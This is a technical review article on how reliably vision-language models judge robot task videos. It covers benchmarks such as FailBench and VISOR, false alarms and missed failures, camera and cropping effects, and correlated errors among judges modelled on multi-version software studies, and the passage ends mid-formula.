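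A failed predicate shows which condition the run broke, while a critique can describe an event that nobody wrote a condition for and may also explain its cause. Of GPT-4V's critiques that caught a real flaw, 69 per cent identified the cause well enough for a robot to act on it.

Guan and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with five tabletop tasks. A language model wrote the program that controlled the arm, GPT-4V criticised a video of the result, and the language model revised the program. After one critique, the arm turned the scissors round before handing them over. At first the arm also deformed a loaf of bread by squeezing it too hard when picking it up, and it took about five rounds of criticism to reduce the force to a minimum.

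In the fifth task, the critique reported an event correctly but didn't identify its cause. The robot had to take a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce, and GPT-4V reported that sauce had dripped onto the counter "while transferring the spoon". The robot needed to hold the spoon above the jar until it stopped dripping. The language model interpreted the critique as being about the movement, so it changed the spoon's path but still didn't add a pause.

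A loop like this is supposed to stop when the judge finds nothing wrong. Without grounding, GPT-4V found nothing wrong in only 6 per cent of cases with no failure, so the loop could keep revising a program that was already fine. The same problem would affect a test suite that required a clean verdict before a policy could be released.

### Free critiques since 2024

As of October 2026, there is no known comparable repeat of the 2024 test. A repeat would show a current model videos in which the robot reaches its goal, ask it to identify any faults without giving it a list, and score its critiques on clean runs as well as flawed ones. Without one, it is unknown whether precision on clean runs has improved. Newer studies address parts of the question and give some reason to think that models still invent faults.

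The closest evidence on clean runs comes from *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify the outcomes of 200 simulated rollouts from each of three policies. Models often labelled successful runs as grasping failures. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google robotics model, did so more than half the time for a policy called DreamZero. Models also tended to report that a gripper had touched an object and tried to grasp it when the gripper had touched nothing. Gemini 3.1 made this mistake in more than half of such cases for some rollouts. Choosing an outcome is a different task from writing free critiques, so these rates don't measure progress since GPT-4V's 6 per cent, but they show that a model from 2026 can report a failure in a run that went well.

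Recent models still struggle with small visual differences. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models compare progress in simulated kitchen tasks, where guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 averaged 0.547, while a model trained on successful and failed rollouts from the policy itself averaged 0.936. Models without this training did well when the frames were far apart in time and poorly when they were close together. GPT-4V may therefore have scored 96 per cent on pairs of clean and flawed videos in large part because the staged flaws were easy to see.

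Training can also improve written explanations. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, which adapts an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to give a yes-or-no verdict and a free-text explanation. It learns from thousands of runs labelled only as success or failure and a smaller number with written explanations. ARMOR feeds its verdict and explanation back into the model for several more rounds, produces several candidate answers, and keeps the one with the lowest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

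ARMOR gives open-ended explanations, but it answers a specific question. In the warehouse tests, that question was whether the robot successfully moved an object from one bin to another. ARMOR's accuracy was 92 and 99 per cent on two simulated datasets and about 73 per cent on two real warehouse datasets, which contained kinds of failure that were not in the training data.

Qi and colleagues don't separate false alarms from missed failures in these scores, but their test sets contain equal numbers of successes and failures, so we can roughly bound the number of false alarms. On one warehouse dataset, ARMOR was wrong on 55 of 200 runs. Even if every error was a false alarm, it passed 45 of the 100 successful runs. That is far better than 6 per cent, but ARMOR had trained on similar runs and only had to decide whether one named task had succeeded.

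One warehouse example shows both the value and the risk of free text. A robot picks up a book, and the cover comes off. An earlier system with a fixed set of failure types labeled this a "grasp failure". Qi and colleagues show that ARMOR's first attempt was also wrong, reporting a forceful collision and describing the impact as "clearly visible". By the third round, it correctly reported that the cover had fallen off. ARMOR refines its reports using the model's own earlier answers and its confidence in them, with no outside check, so a confident invention could survive the same process. Damaged books were also a known problem in that dataset, so this wasn't a failure nobody had thought of.

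The scoring of ARMOR's explanations also discourages unexpected findings. A second language model compares each explanation with one that a person wrote, so mentioning a real hazard that the person had left out would not raise the score. Guan and colleagues at least had a person check whether an unexpected critique was true.

Several other systems generate explanations only after a failure. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, have a model explain failures from robot arms, indoor navigation and self-driving cars, and then group similar explanations into types. Nobody has to write the types beforehand, so the method can show developers a recurring problem that they hadn't named. *ReCoVLA* (2026) also sends only failed rollouts to its model, which assigns each one a category and a confidence score. Because every run the judge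 receives in these two systems contains a fault, a judge that always finds fault would cause little trouble, and neither system shows what the judge would do with a clean run.

*FailPatch* (2026) looks for flaws in successful rollouts. It prompts a model to decide whether each success was reliable and lists the flaws that should count against it: a failed grasp, a visible collision, an incorrect placement, the wrong object, a long stall or a retry. This goes beyond task success, and the list probably leaves the model less room to invent flaws. But the model is still applying a written check, and a robot that offered someone scissors point first would break none of its rules.

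*Agentic-VLA* (2026) uses a model as an open-ended judge. While the robot is working, the model looks at the current image and recent movements, identifies potential problems and suggests improvements. One sample suggestion is to aim for the centre of the object because the grasp point is too close to its edge. Such advice can prevent a failure before any check would detect it. But if the grasp point was already fine, the same advice makes the robot correct a fault that doesn't exist.

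## What the judge cannot see

A judge can miss a failure because nothing prompts it to check for that kind of problem, or because the recording doesn't show the problem clearly enough. For example, a judge may see the blades clearly when a robot holds out scissors point first, but still pass the robot because it didn't consider whether this was dangerous. It may also check whether a plug is fully in its socket and pass the robot because the small gap isn't clear in the recording.

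Success detection helps separate these causes. The question names the task, so the model knows what to check, and a wrong answer usually means it misread the frames. Such tests give only indirect evidence about the limits of open-ended judging. A model that can't tell whether a plug is seated when asked is unlikely to report a loose plug unprompted, but it might still report a puddle, which is much bigger.

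### One question, fourteen sources

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench from twelve sources of real-robot recordings and two of simulated ones, keeping each source's success or failure labels. They inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label. Of the 2,197 attempts, 1,176 are failures. About three quarters of the failures happened without anyone staging a mistake or altering the data.

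The thirteen detectors are six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work and five trained to detect robot failures. Models that accept video received the clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. Gemma 4 31B, an open model also from Google, scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.69. The weakest model scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

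Scores vary a great deal from one source to another. The table shows six of the fourteen.

| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with staged mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Policies compared across several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding with low-cost arms | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
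| Fifteen kinds of skill under remote control | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Assembly on a standard task board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

In the assembly clips, a person remotely controls an arm that fits parts to a test board and removes them. No model scored above 0.60 on these clips in the main comparison. Gemma scored between 0.61 and 0.65 when the team reran it on the same 124 clips, in some cases with cropped or masked images, but that is still far below the 0.95 it scored on staged mistakes.

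Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in the evidence each verdict needs. Models do well when they only need to see which object moved, but perform close to chance when success depends on contact. A seated peg or a closed gripper may take up only a few dozen pixels in a shot framed to show the whole workspace.

That explanation fits the scores, but the team didn't label each failure by the kind of evidence it required. The sources also differ in their cameras, objects and labelling rules, any of which could affect the results. The team also suggests that the assembly clips may require knowledge of that particular board. A model that has never encountered the board's connectors could detect every detail and still fail to recognize a properly seated one. Although a sharper camera would not help with that, a reference photograph might.

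### Training a model for the job

In FailBench, all five detectors trained on examples of robot failures scored lower than the general models they were built from, by 0.002 to 0.088.

The developers of one of them, RoboFAC-7B, reported 80.6 per cent accuracy, but 79.7 per cent of their test set was failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested the model on 60 clips from the same source, half of them successes, it labelled 58 as failures.

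Guardian, the detector by Pacaud and colleagues, had the smallest loss. It beat its base model on two sources that its developers had prepared, scoring 0.85 against 0.56 on one and 0.74 against 0.58 on the other. On the remaining eleven sources that contain both outcomes, it averaged 0.596 against the base model's 0.639.

Specialised training can still help on a particular robot. Pacaud and colleagues connected a real arm to a verifier that checked each step and prompted another attempt when it detected a failure. Over 60 ordinary runs of three tasks, the arm succeeded 34 times without a verifier, 28 with Guardian's untrained base model and 44 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the run, the totals were 9, 25 and 38. The untrained model helped when things went wrong often, but in ordinary runs its mistakes outweighed its benefits. Guardian had not trained on these tasks,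 although the arm was the same type as in one of the two FailBench sources on which it did well.

A newer detector shows a similar pattern. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a model trained on 52,598 robot episodes. The model had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on 268 new episodes from a familiar type of robot. On 459 episodes from laboratories and robots outside its training data, Chen reports an AUROC of 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the base model without this training. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

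The base model's score is an encouraging sign for newer models, some of which may well beat 0.77 on FailBench. But the two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different videos and because AUROC measures how well a model ranks runs without requiring it to decide which ones pass.

### When the frames are unclear

Gemma writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the traces that led to wrong verdicts. Many of these traces describe the relevant part of the scene and include a doubt, but the model still answered "success". One trace about a failed stacking attempt ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." Another leaves unresolved whether a toy is in a drawer or only at its opening.

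In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, but according to Gemma's trace, the apple is clearly visible inside it. In another, the robot has to pick up some grapes, but its jaws never close. From one camera the grapes appear to be between the jaws, while two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success".

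In other traces, the judge relies on the robot's movements and neglects the result. Gemma counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also passed runs in which the goal was impossible because the bowl meant to receive an object stayed upside down throughout.

The team read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and took most of the examples from this one model. It warns that the observations have no statistical support. On a source made up entirely of failed kitchen runs, Gemini 3 Flash passed 18 of 30 in the main test and 13 of 30 in a repeat, which is consistent with the observations.

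The team found that Gemma's reasoning traces averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so the errors don't come from too little reasoning on hard clips. Extra reasoning may still help, because a difficult clip could cause both a long trace and a wrong answer.

GPT-4o was similarly lenient when it graded artificial videos. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies inside a video world model, which generates the next frames from the robot's actions. GPT-4o scored each 30-second video from 0 to 5 for progress on a named task, using one frame per second. In a comparison of about 100 scores, GPT-4o's averaged about one point higher than human ones. It sometimes gave a 4 or a 5 when the scene had hardly changed.

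Part of the leniency may come from the scoring procedure. GPT-4o graded the two halves of each video separately and the higher grade became the final score, so one overgenerous grade could inflate the result.

Despite these errors, the scores put eight policies in nearly the same order as real-robot tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.970. A judge that is too generous to every policy can still rank them well. But finding individual failures requires a correct verdict on each run, which a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee.

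### Two models with opposite errors

VISOR, by Saurabh and colleagues, shows how differently two models can err on the same videos. It used 1,032 simulated runs, half successes and half failures, from the 2025 grading study by Valle and colleagues. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged every run ten times.

As in VISOR's preliminary trial, recall is the share of good runs that a model passed, and precision is the share of its passes that were right. Because the set is evenly split, these two numbers also give the share of failed runs that slipped through:

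failed runs passed = recall × (1 / precision − 1)

For Gemini on the "move near" task, that is 0.730 × (1 / 0.561 − 1), or about 57 per cent.

| Task | GPT-4.1: precision | GPT-4.1: recall | GPT-4.1: failed runs passed | Gemini: precision | Gemini: recall | Gemini: failed runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 0.84 | 0.25 | 5% | 0.56 | 0.73 | 57% |
| Pick up | 0.78 | 0.54 | 16% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 54% |
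| Put in | 0.98 | 0.74 | 2% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 18% |
| Put on | 0.96 | 0.75 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 42% |

Gemini passed more than half of the failed runs on two tasks. GPT-4.1 passed few failed runs on any task, but it rejected three quarters of the good runs on "move near". Balanced accuracy on that task works out at about 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.58 for Gemini, so the two models were about equally poor at telling good runs from bad. The main difference was that Gemini tended to pass runs and GPT-4.1 to reject them.

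Poor vision may not be the only reason for the low scores on "move near". The prompt doesn't mention the simulator's 5 cm limit, so GPT-4.1 could have estimated a gap correctly but applied a stricter idea of "near".

When Saurabh and colleagues examined the errors, they found that the models often passed runs in which the robot almost completed the task or went through the right motions without finishing. The models also passed some runs involving the wrong object. In one, the robot was told to put a Pepsi can in the basket but put in a Coca-Cola can. These errors were more common with Gemini.

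### Defects that the prompt had named

The second VISOR test, in which the models grade a successful run as high, medium or low quality, is closer to open-ended judging. The best result was GPT-4.1's on "put on", where it matched the human grade 48 per cent of the time, but on "move near" it matched only 19 per cent of the time. Gemini's match rate ranged from 21 to 30 per cent across the four tasks, below the third or so expected from random guessing.

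Saurabh and colleagues found that the models often missed hesitation, vibration, an unstable grasp, a slight collision or a brief loss of control. The models also tended to grade a run by its final state and overlook problems in the middle. They often graded a run too high when the robot dropped or hit an object near the end.

The models missed hesitation and collisions even though the prompt's rules named both, so they would probably have missed them with a more general question too. The quality test is therefore stronger evidence than the success test against relying on open-ended judges, at least for small or brief defects. However, it covers only simulated video and two models from 2025, and the human grades also involve some judgement.

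The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their mistakes. Saurabh and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. When judging success or failure, GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.979 and 0.994, depending on the task, and Gemini averaged at least 0.9999 on all four tasks. On "pick up", Gemini was wrong about 35 per cent of the time, although its average confidence on that task rounds to 1.0000.

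The team also compared uncertainty with the size of each error, counting both wrong verdicts and wrong grades. The highest rank correlation was 0.31, for Gemini on "put in", and several others were close to zero. A tester who sent only the low-confidence verdicts to a person would therefore miss many errors. Asking the models again wouldn't help much, since both gave nearly the same results in all ten repetitions.

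Judging a video cost about $0.03 and took about 7 seconds. At that rate, judging all 6,000 runs from the 2025 study one after another would cost about $180 and take just under twelve hours. For a handful of videos, Saurabh and colleagues consider a person faster and more reliable. A person can also stop watching as soon as a run has clearly failed.

### Whether the question moves the error

In the 2024 test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4V found fault with nearly every clean video. Gemma, by contrast, tended to judge failed runs as successful. The differences in models and videos could explain this, but the question each model was asked may also have contributed.

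A model asked "Did the robot succeed?" can answer "yes" unless something in the frames clearly contradicts it. If asked to list undesirable behaviour, it may be inclined to name some, because an empty list can look like an incomplete answer. If so, the wording influences which mistake the model makes when the frames are unclear. An open question would then replace some false successes with invented faults, without making a plug or a gripper easier to see.

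This is an interpretation, because none of these teams put both questions to the same model about the same videos. There is also evidence against a simple version of it, since each model has a tendency of its own, whatever the effect of the question. GPT-4.1 was far too strict on one task in VISOR, even though it was answering a closed question. Two of the specialised detectors in FailBench answered "failure" to almost everything, and the models that reported false grasping failures in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* only had to choose an outcome.

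Pacaud and colleagues came closest to testing the wording when they ran GPT-4o with and without a prompt that makes the model question itself before answering. Self-questioning reduced its accuracy from 0.79 to 0.66 on one set of real recordings. On two others, its accuracy in judging executed actions barely changed. A prompt can make a large difference, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the extra errors were false successes or false alarms.

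A simple, direct test would be to give one model the same frames with each question in turn, then count both the failed runs it passes and the good runs it faults. If the wording only trades one kind of error for the other, one count should fall as the other rises.

### More views and closer views

If the frames don't show the failure clearly, a tester can supply better evidence, for example by adding cameras. Pacaud and colleagues found that using several views instead of one raised their trained model's accuracy on executed actions from 0.72 to 0.83 when each view was a separate image. When they tiled the views into a single grid, accuracy rose less, from 0.69 to 0.74.

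More cameras don't always solve the problem. The assembly clips in FailBench already had three views, and so did the grapes example, where the evidence was in the input but the model failed to reconcile one view with the others.

An extra view can even make the verdict worse. When Jeon and colleagues let GPT-4o use the wrist camera to judge success, the rank correlation with real-robot results fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Their videos were artificial, and the wrist view contained most of the visual errors, so the drop may not carry over to real cameras. The drop still shows that a poor view can mislead a judge that also has better ones.

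Cropping can also make the relevant object fill more of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a box around the area needed to judge the outcome. They cropped the fixed camera views to that box and gave the cropped images to a detector. They left the views from wrist cameras and other moving cameras uncropped.

With Gemini 3 Flash doing both jobs, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, a gain of 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 63 is unlikely to be chance, but it came from changing 383 verdicts.

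The benefit also varied widely. On one simulated source, accuracy rose by almost 11 points, but the same boxes did not improve it when Gemma was the detector. On the bin-picking recordings, Gemini's accuracy fell by 4.5 points. The closer view helped little on the assembly clips, the hardest cases, where Gemini's accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped area worked less well. This suggests the method helps mainly by removing distractions. Enlarging an image can't add detail the camera never recorded.

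Cropping is also harder to use with an open question. The model that draws the box must be given the task to check, and someone looking for an unspecified failure can't say in advance where it will be. A box around the bowl and the drawer would cut out a glass that the robot's elbow knocked over at the edge of the table.

### Force, sound and the robot's own log

Other sensors could supply some of the contact evidence that cameras miss. For example, a microphone might pick up a click when a connector locks. Four of the FailBench sources include force or audio recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only images and instructions, so their results can't show how much these signals would help. A judge would also have to interpret the signal correctly, since a connector could produce a spike in force whether it locks or jams.

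Logged state is often the most direct evidence. A simulator already records object positions, so there is little reason to ask a VLM to estimate the gap between them. A real robot does not log object positions, but it usually records its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. In the grapes example, the gripper reading would have shown that the jaws never closed, whatever the first camera suggested, but it would not have shown a grape rolling off the table.

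## Whether judges share their designers' blind spots

Unlike a gripper's own reading, the verdict of a judge that works from video depends on where someone put the camera. It also depends on other choices made by the people who wrote the check. If they never thought of spilled soup, they may have pointed the camera away from the floor, left spills out of the prompt and staged no spills when they tested the judge. The judge would then have the same blind spot as the check, and would miss spills systematically rather than by chance.

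A judge could also share a blind spot with the robot's policy if both start from the same model. It could share one with other judges too, because they all learn from overlapping human text and video.

### What the designer hands to the judge

Designers can pass their blind spots to a judge most directly through the prompt. VISOR's quality prompt confined the model to the rules that had guided the human graders, so both would miss a flaw outside those rules. An open question removes the list of rules, but designers still pick the examples that go with it. Someone who hasn't seen the check could write the prompt instead. The next section covers reviewers who haven't seen the checker's code.

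No known robot study compares prompts from different writers. The nearest evidence is about text, and it is discouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models that compare written answers and finds that changing the prompt's style does not eliminate their shared errors. But changing the style is a weak test of using different writers, because rewording a prompt that never mentions the floor does not add the floor to it.

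Camera placement affects every judge that receives the same recording. One FailBench source filmed its robot from above and from near the table, but Navasardyan and colleagues used only the view from above, so none of the thirteen detectors received the view from near the table. More views can help, as the Guardian experiments showed, although a model may still fail to reconcile them. Force and sound data, which the FailBench tests left out, would do more to prevent these shared blind spots, because a microphone can still record when the robot's arm blocks the camera.

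Frame selection can create a shared blind spot in the same way. Two of the FailBench sources provide only a start frame and an end frame. If the robot drops an object and picks it up again in between, no detector can report the drop from those frames. One simple remedy is to give two judges different frames. If each gets one frame every half second, shifting one set by a quarter of a second halves the longest gap between frames. A tester could also choose frames around sudden changes in the logged force or speed. Both remedies are plausible, but no known study has tested either on open-ended judges.

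Designers also choose the failures they test a judge on, and their choice can hide a blind spot even if it doesn't cause one. Developers often create failures by editing a good recording or pairing it with the wrong instruction. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that this can leave a visible trace, which a detector may learn to recognise instead of the failure. This explanation would fit Guardian's results, since Guardian beat its base model on the two sources its own developers had prepared but did worse than the base model on average on the rest.

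FailBench partly blocks this route by testing on other people's recordings. But the benchmark needs clear yes-or-no labels, so its team left out rollouts that fell between success and failure: those an operator had called suboptimal in one source, those with partial progress in another, and those scored four out of five in a third. That was sensible for measuring success detection, but it also removed many of the rollouts in which a robot might have done the job badly, where an open-ended judge should be most useful. Natural failures can also lack variety. In the bin-picking source, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts.

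### When the judge and the policy are related

The π0 policy starts from PaliGemma, a Google VLM. FailSense, one of the detectors in FailBench, starts from PaliGemma 2. If a base model tends to confuse two brands of soft drink, a policy that inherits the confusion may pick up the wrong can, and a judge that inherits it may mark the run as a success.

FailBench can't show whether judges share their designers' blind spots, because FailSense scores about the same as guessing on nearly everything. Studies of written answers do show how shared errors can mislead a judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one language model's answers to mark those of others. When the judge and another model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Every judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often by more when they came from the same company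 or had the same architecture.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version with known answers. Judges also favoured models from other families that tended to make the same mistakes as they did. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it.

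A robot policy produces movements, and training on robot data changes the base model, so those numbers are weak evidence of the effect's size in robotics. The obvious precaution is to choose an unrelated judge. *VLTest* (2026), a method for finding errors in VLMs, uses a judge that shares no model family or vision encoder with the models under test. This removes the direct connection, but unrelated models can still have learned from the same material.

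### Twenty-seven programs

Decades ago, software engineers faced a similar problem with critical systems such as aircraft controls. They proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most of the programs agreed on. The argument that this would be very reliable depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared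 the results with those of a 28th program, which they treated as correct.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 126 (worked back from the published test statistic). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

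Copying is unlikely to explain the common faults, because they occurred at both universities. The problem itself made some mistakes easy to make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do.

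Knight and Leveson acknowledge that all 28 programs might share a fault, which no test would have revealed. They thought this very unlikely, and such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion. But a robot benchmark also can't reveal a failure that both its annotators and its judges overlook. Some engineers had proposed accepting an output whenever two programs agreed, to avoid having to check it. A tester who treats agreement between two VLMs as the truth likewise assumes that the two won't make the same mistake.

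The experiment covered one small program, and the two researchers warned that the result might not extend to others. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Why separate judges miss the same failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a mathematical model of coincident failures. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain this model using the idea that some inputs are harder than others. The same reasoning applies to judges.

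Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a judge, picked at random from those a tester might use, misses the failure in rollout *x*. If two judges are picked separately, their misses are independent for any single rollout, so both miss the failure with probability θ(*x*)².

The tester doesn't know in advance which failure will come up, so the relevant number is the average of θ² over all failures, written E[θ²]. Let *m* be the mean miss rate, E[θ]. The variance of θ is its average squared distance from *m*:

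Var(θ) = E[(θ − *m*)²] = E[θ²] − 2*m*E[θ] + *m*² = E[θ²] − *m*²

Moving *m*² to the other side gives the chance that both judges miss:

E[θ²] = *m*² + Var(θ)

If two judges missed failures independently, the probability that both miss the same one would be just *m*². The variance added to it can't be negative, so they miss together at least that often, and more often whenever some failures are harder to catch than others.

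Suppose 80 per cent of failures are easy and 20 per cent are hard:

| Failures | Share | One judge misses | Two judges both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| All | 100% | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The mean miss rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the two judges' misses were independent, both would miss the same failure with probability 0.26², or about 0.07. The variance of the miss rate adds about 0.10, which brings the probability to about 0.17, or two and a half times as high.

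A failure that one judge misses is more likely to be hard. Each judge misses 26 per cent of all failures, and hard cases account for 18 of those 26 percentage points, so a missed failure has a 69 per cent chance of being hard. The other judge will therefore miss it about 65 per cent of the time, rather than the usual 26 per cent.

Adding more judges of the same sort doesn't help much. Three judges would all miss the same 15 per cent of failures, and eleven would all miss the same 6 per cent. If their misses were independent, eleven judges would all miss fewer than one failure in a million. A majority vote of three cuts the miss rate on easy failures from 0.10 to 0.03, but raises it on hard ones from 0.90 to 0.97, because a judge that notices a hard failure is usually outvoted. The overall miss rate is 0.22, not much better than a single judge's.

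Littlewood and colleagues point out that difficulty in this model also depends on how people made the programs. For a judge, it depends on the prompt, the frames and the camera. If the floor is out of shot, a spill is hard for every judge to detect, so a designer's choice of camera angle can cause a shared error even among judges that don't communicate. Tilting the camera down may make the spill easy for all of them to detect.

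### Judges that find different failures hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people write by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>, and the chance of a joint failure becomes:

E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] = *m*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

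The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose the tester pairs the video judge from the table with a check based on force and sound. This check misses 30 per cent of the failures that are easy on video, but only 10 per cent of those that are hard on video. Its mean miss rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as the judge's. The chance that both miss a failure is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.04. With a second video judge of equal accuracy instead of the check, the chance would be 0.17.

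Those numbers are invented to show what is possible. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and insist that engineers measure the dependence. They also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different, since if it is much less reliable, the pair can be worse than two copies of the better method. The check in this example might add nothing when soup runs quietly off a table, because that makes little noise and no contact force.

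### Error overlap in FailBench

FailBench offers a rough test of these ideas on robot videos. For each pair of detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of samples that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This ratio is 1 if both detectors get exactly the same samples wrong and 0 if they have no wrong samples in common. It averaged 0.28 over all 78 pairs, which the team takes to mean that the detectors mostly fail on different samples.

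An overlap of 0.28 looks low, but independent detectors would overlap even less. If two detectors have error rates *p* and *q*, independence predicts:

overlap = *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

With all samples pooled, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B have error rates near 0.26 and 0.24. The formula gives a predicted overlap of 0.062 / 0.438, or about 0.14, while the observed overlap is 0.27. The predictions in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and do not come from the FailBench team.

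| Pair | Predicted under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Gemini and Gemma were both wrong on roughly 230 of the 2,197 samples, compared with about 140 expected if their errors were independent. Both models come from Google, but their errors overlap about as much with each other as with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. There is no obvious sign that sharing a developer increases the overlap, though three pairs are too few to rule it out.

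The average overlap of 0.28 also obscures differences in bias between detectors. The highest overlap, 0.82, is between two detectors that answer "failure" to almost everything, so both are wrong on nearly all the successes. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, has an overlap of only 0.04 with the smallest Qwen model. On 30 failed kitchen runs, RoboFAC caught every failure and the Qwen model caught 23 per cent. Detectors with opposite biases make errors on different samples even if neither can tell what happened. The published overlaps mix missed failures with false alarms, so they don't show how often two judges miss the same failure.

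When the team excluded the two detectors that almost always output "failure", the other eleven were all wrong on the same 59 samples, or 2.7 per cent. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such samples would be far below one. Some of the 59 may be mislabelled, which would make correct detectors look wrong. The team checked only part of the benchmark by hand.

A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, and the best one alone scored 0.76. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82 (again calculated from the pooled accuracies). On the assembly clips, the vote scored 0.55, below the best single detector's 0.60. The difficulty model predicts this result when most of the detectors are wrong. The vote costs about three times as much to run.

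Hard images alone could produce the whole excess, so none of this proves that the models learned the same mistakes. If the gripper hides a plug in every frame, for example, even models with unrelated training would have to guess from the robot's movements, and their guesses could easily match.

### Errors that come from shared learning

Some evidence from outside robotics suggests that unclear pictures aren't the only cause. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked inside two older VLMs for the visual evidence needed to name an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that this evidence was present but unused in 84 per cent of one model's errors and 70 per cent of the other's. These were simpler questions than whether a plug is seated.

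*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents samples on which three separately trained VLMs gave the same confident wrong answer without relying on the relevant part of the image. If models fall back on what is usually true, they will tend to agree, because they have all learned it from similar material. A robot video labelled "put the apple in the bowl" usually ends with the apple in the bowl, so judges that fall back this way could all report success when the robot has failed.

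The largest studies of shared errors use text. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no known connection.

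That measure doesn't carry over directly to success detection. With only "success" and "failure" to choose from, two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. What matters there is how often both are wrong, after allowing for their accuracy. Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

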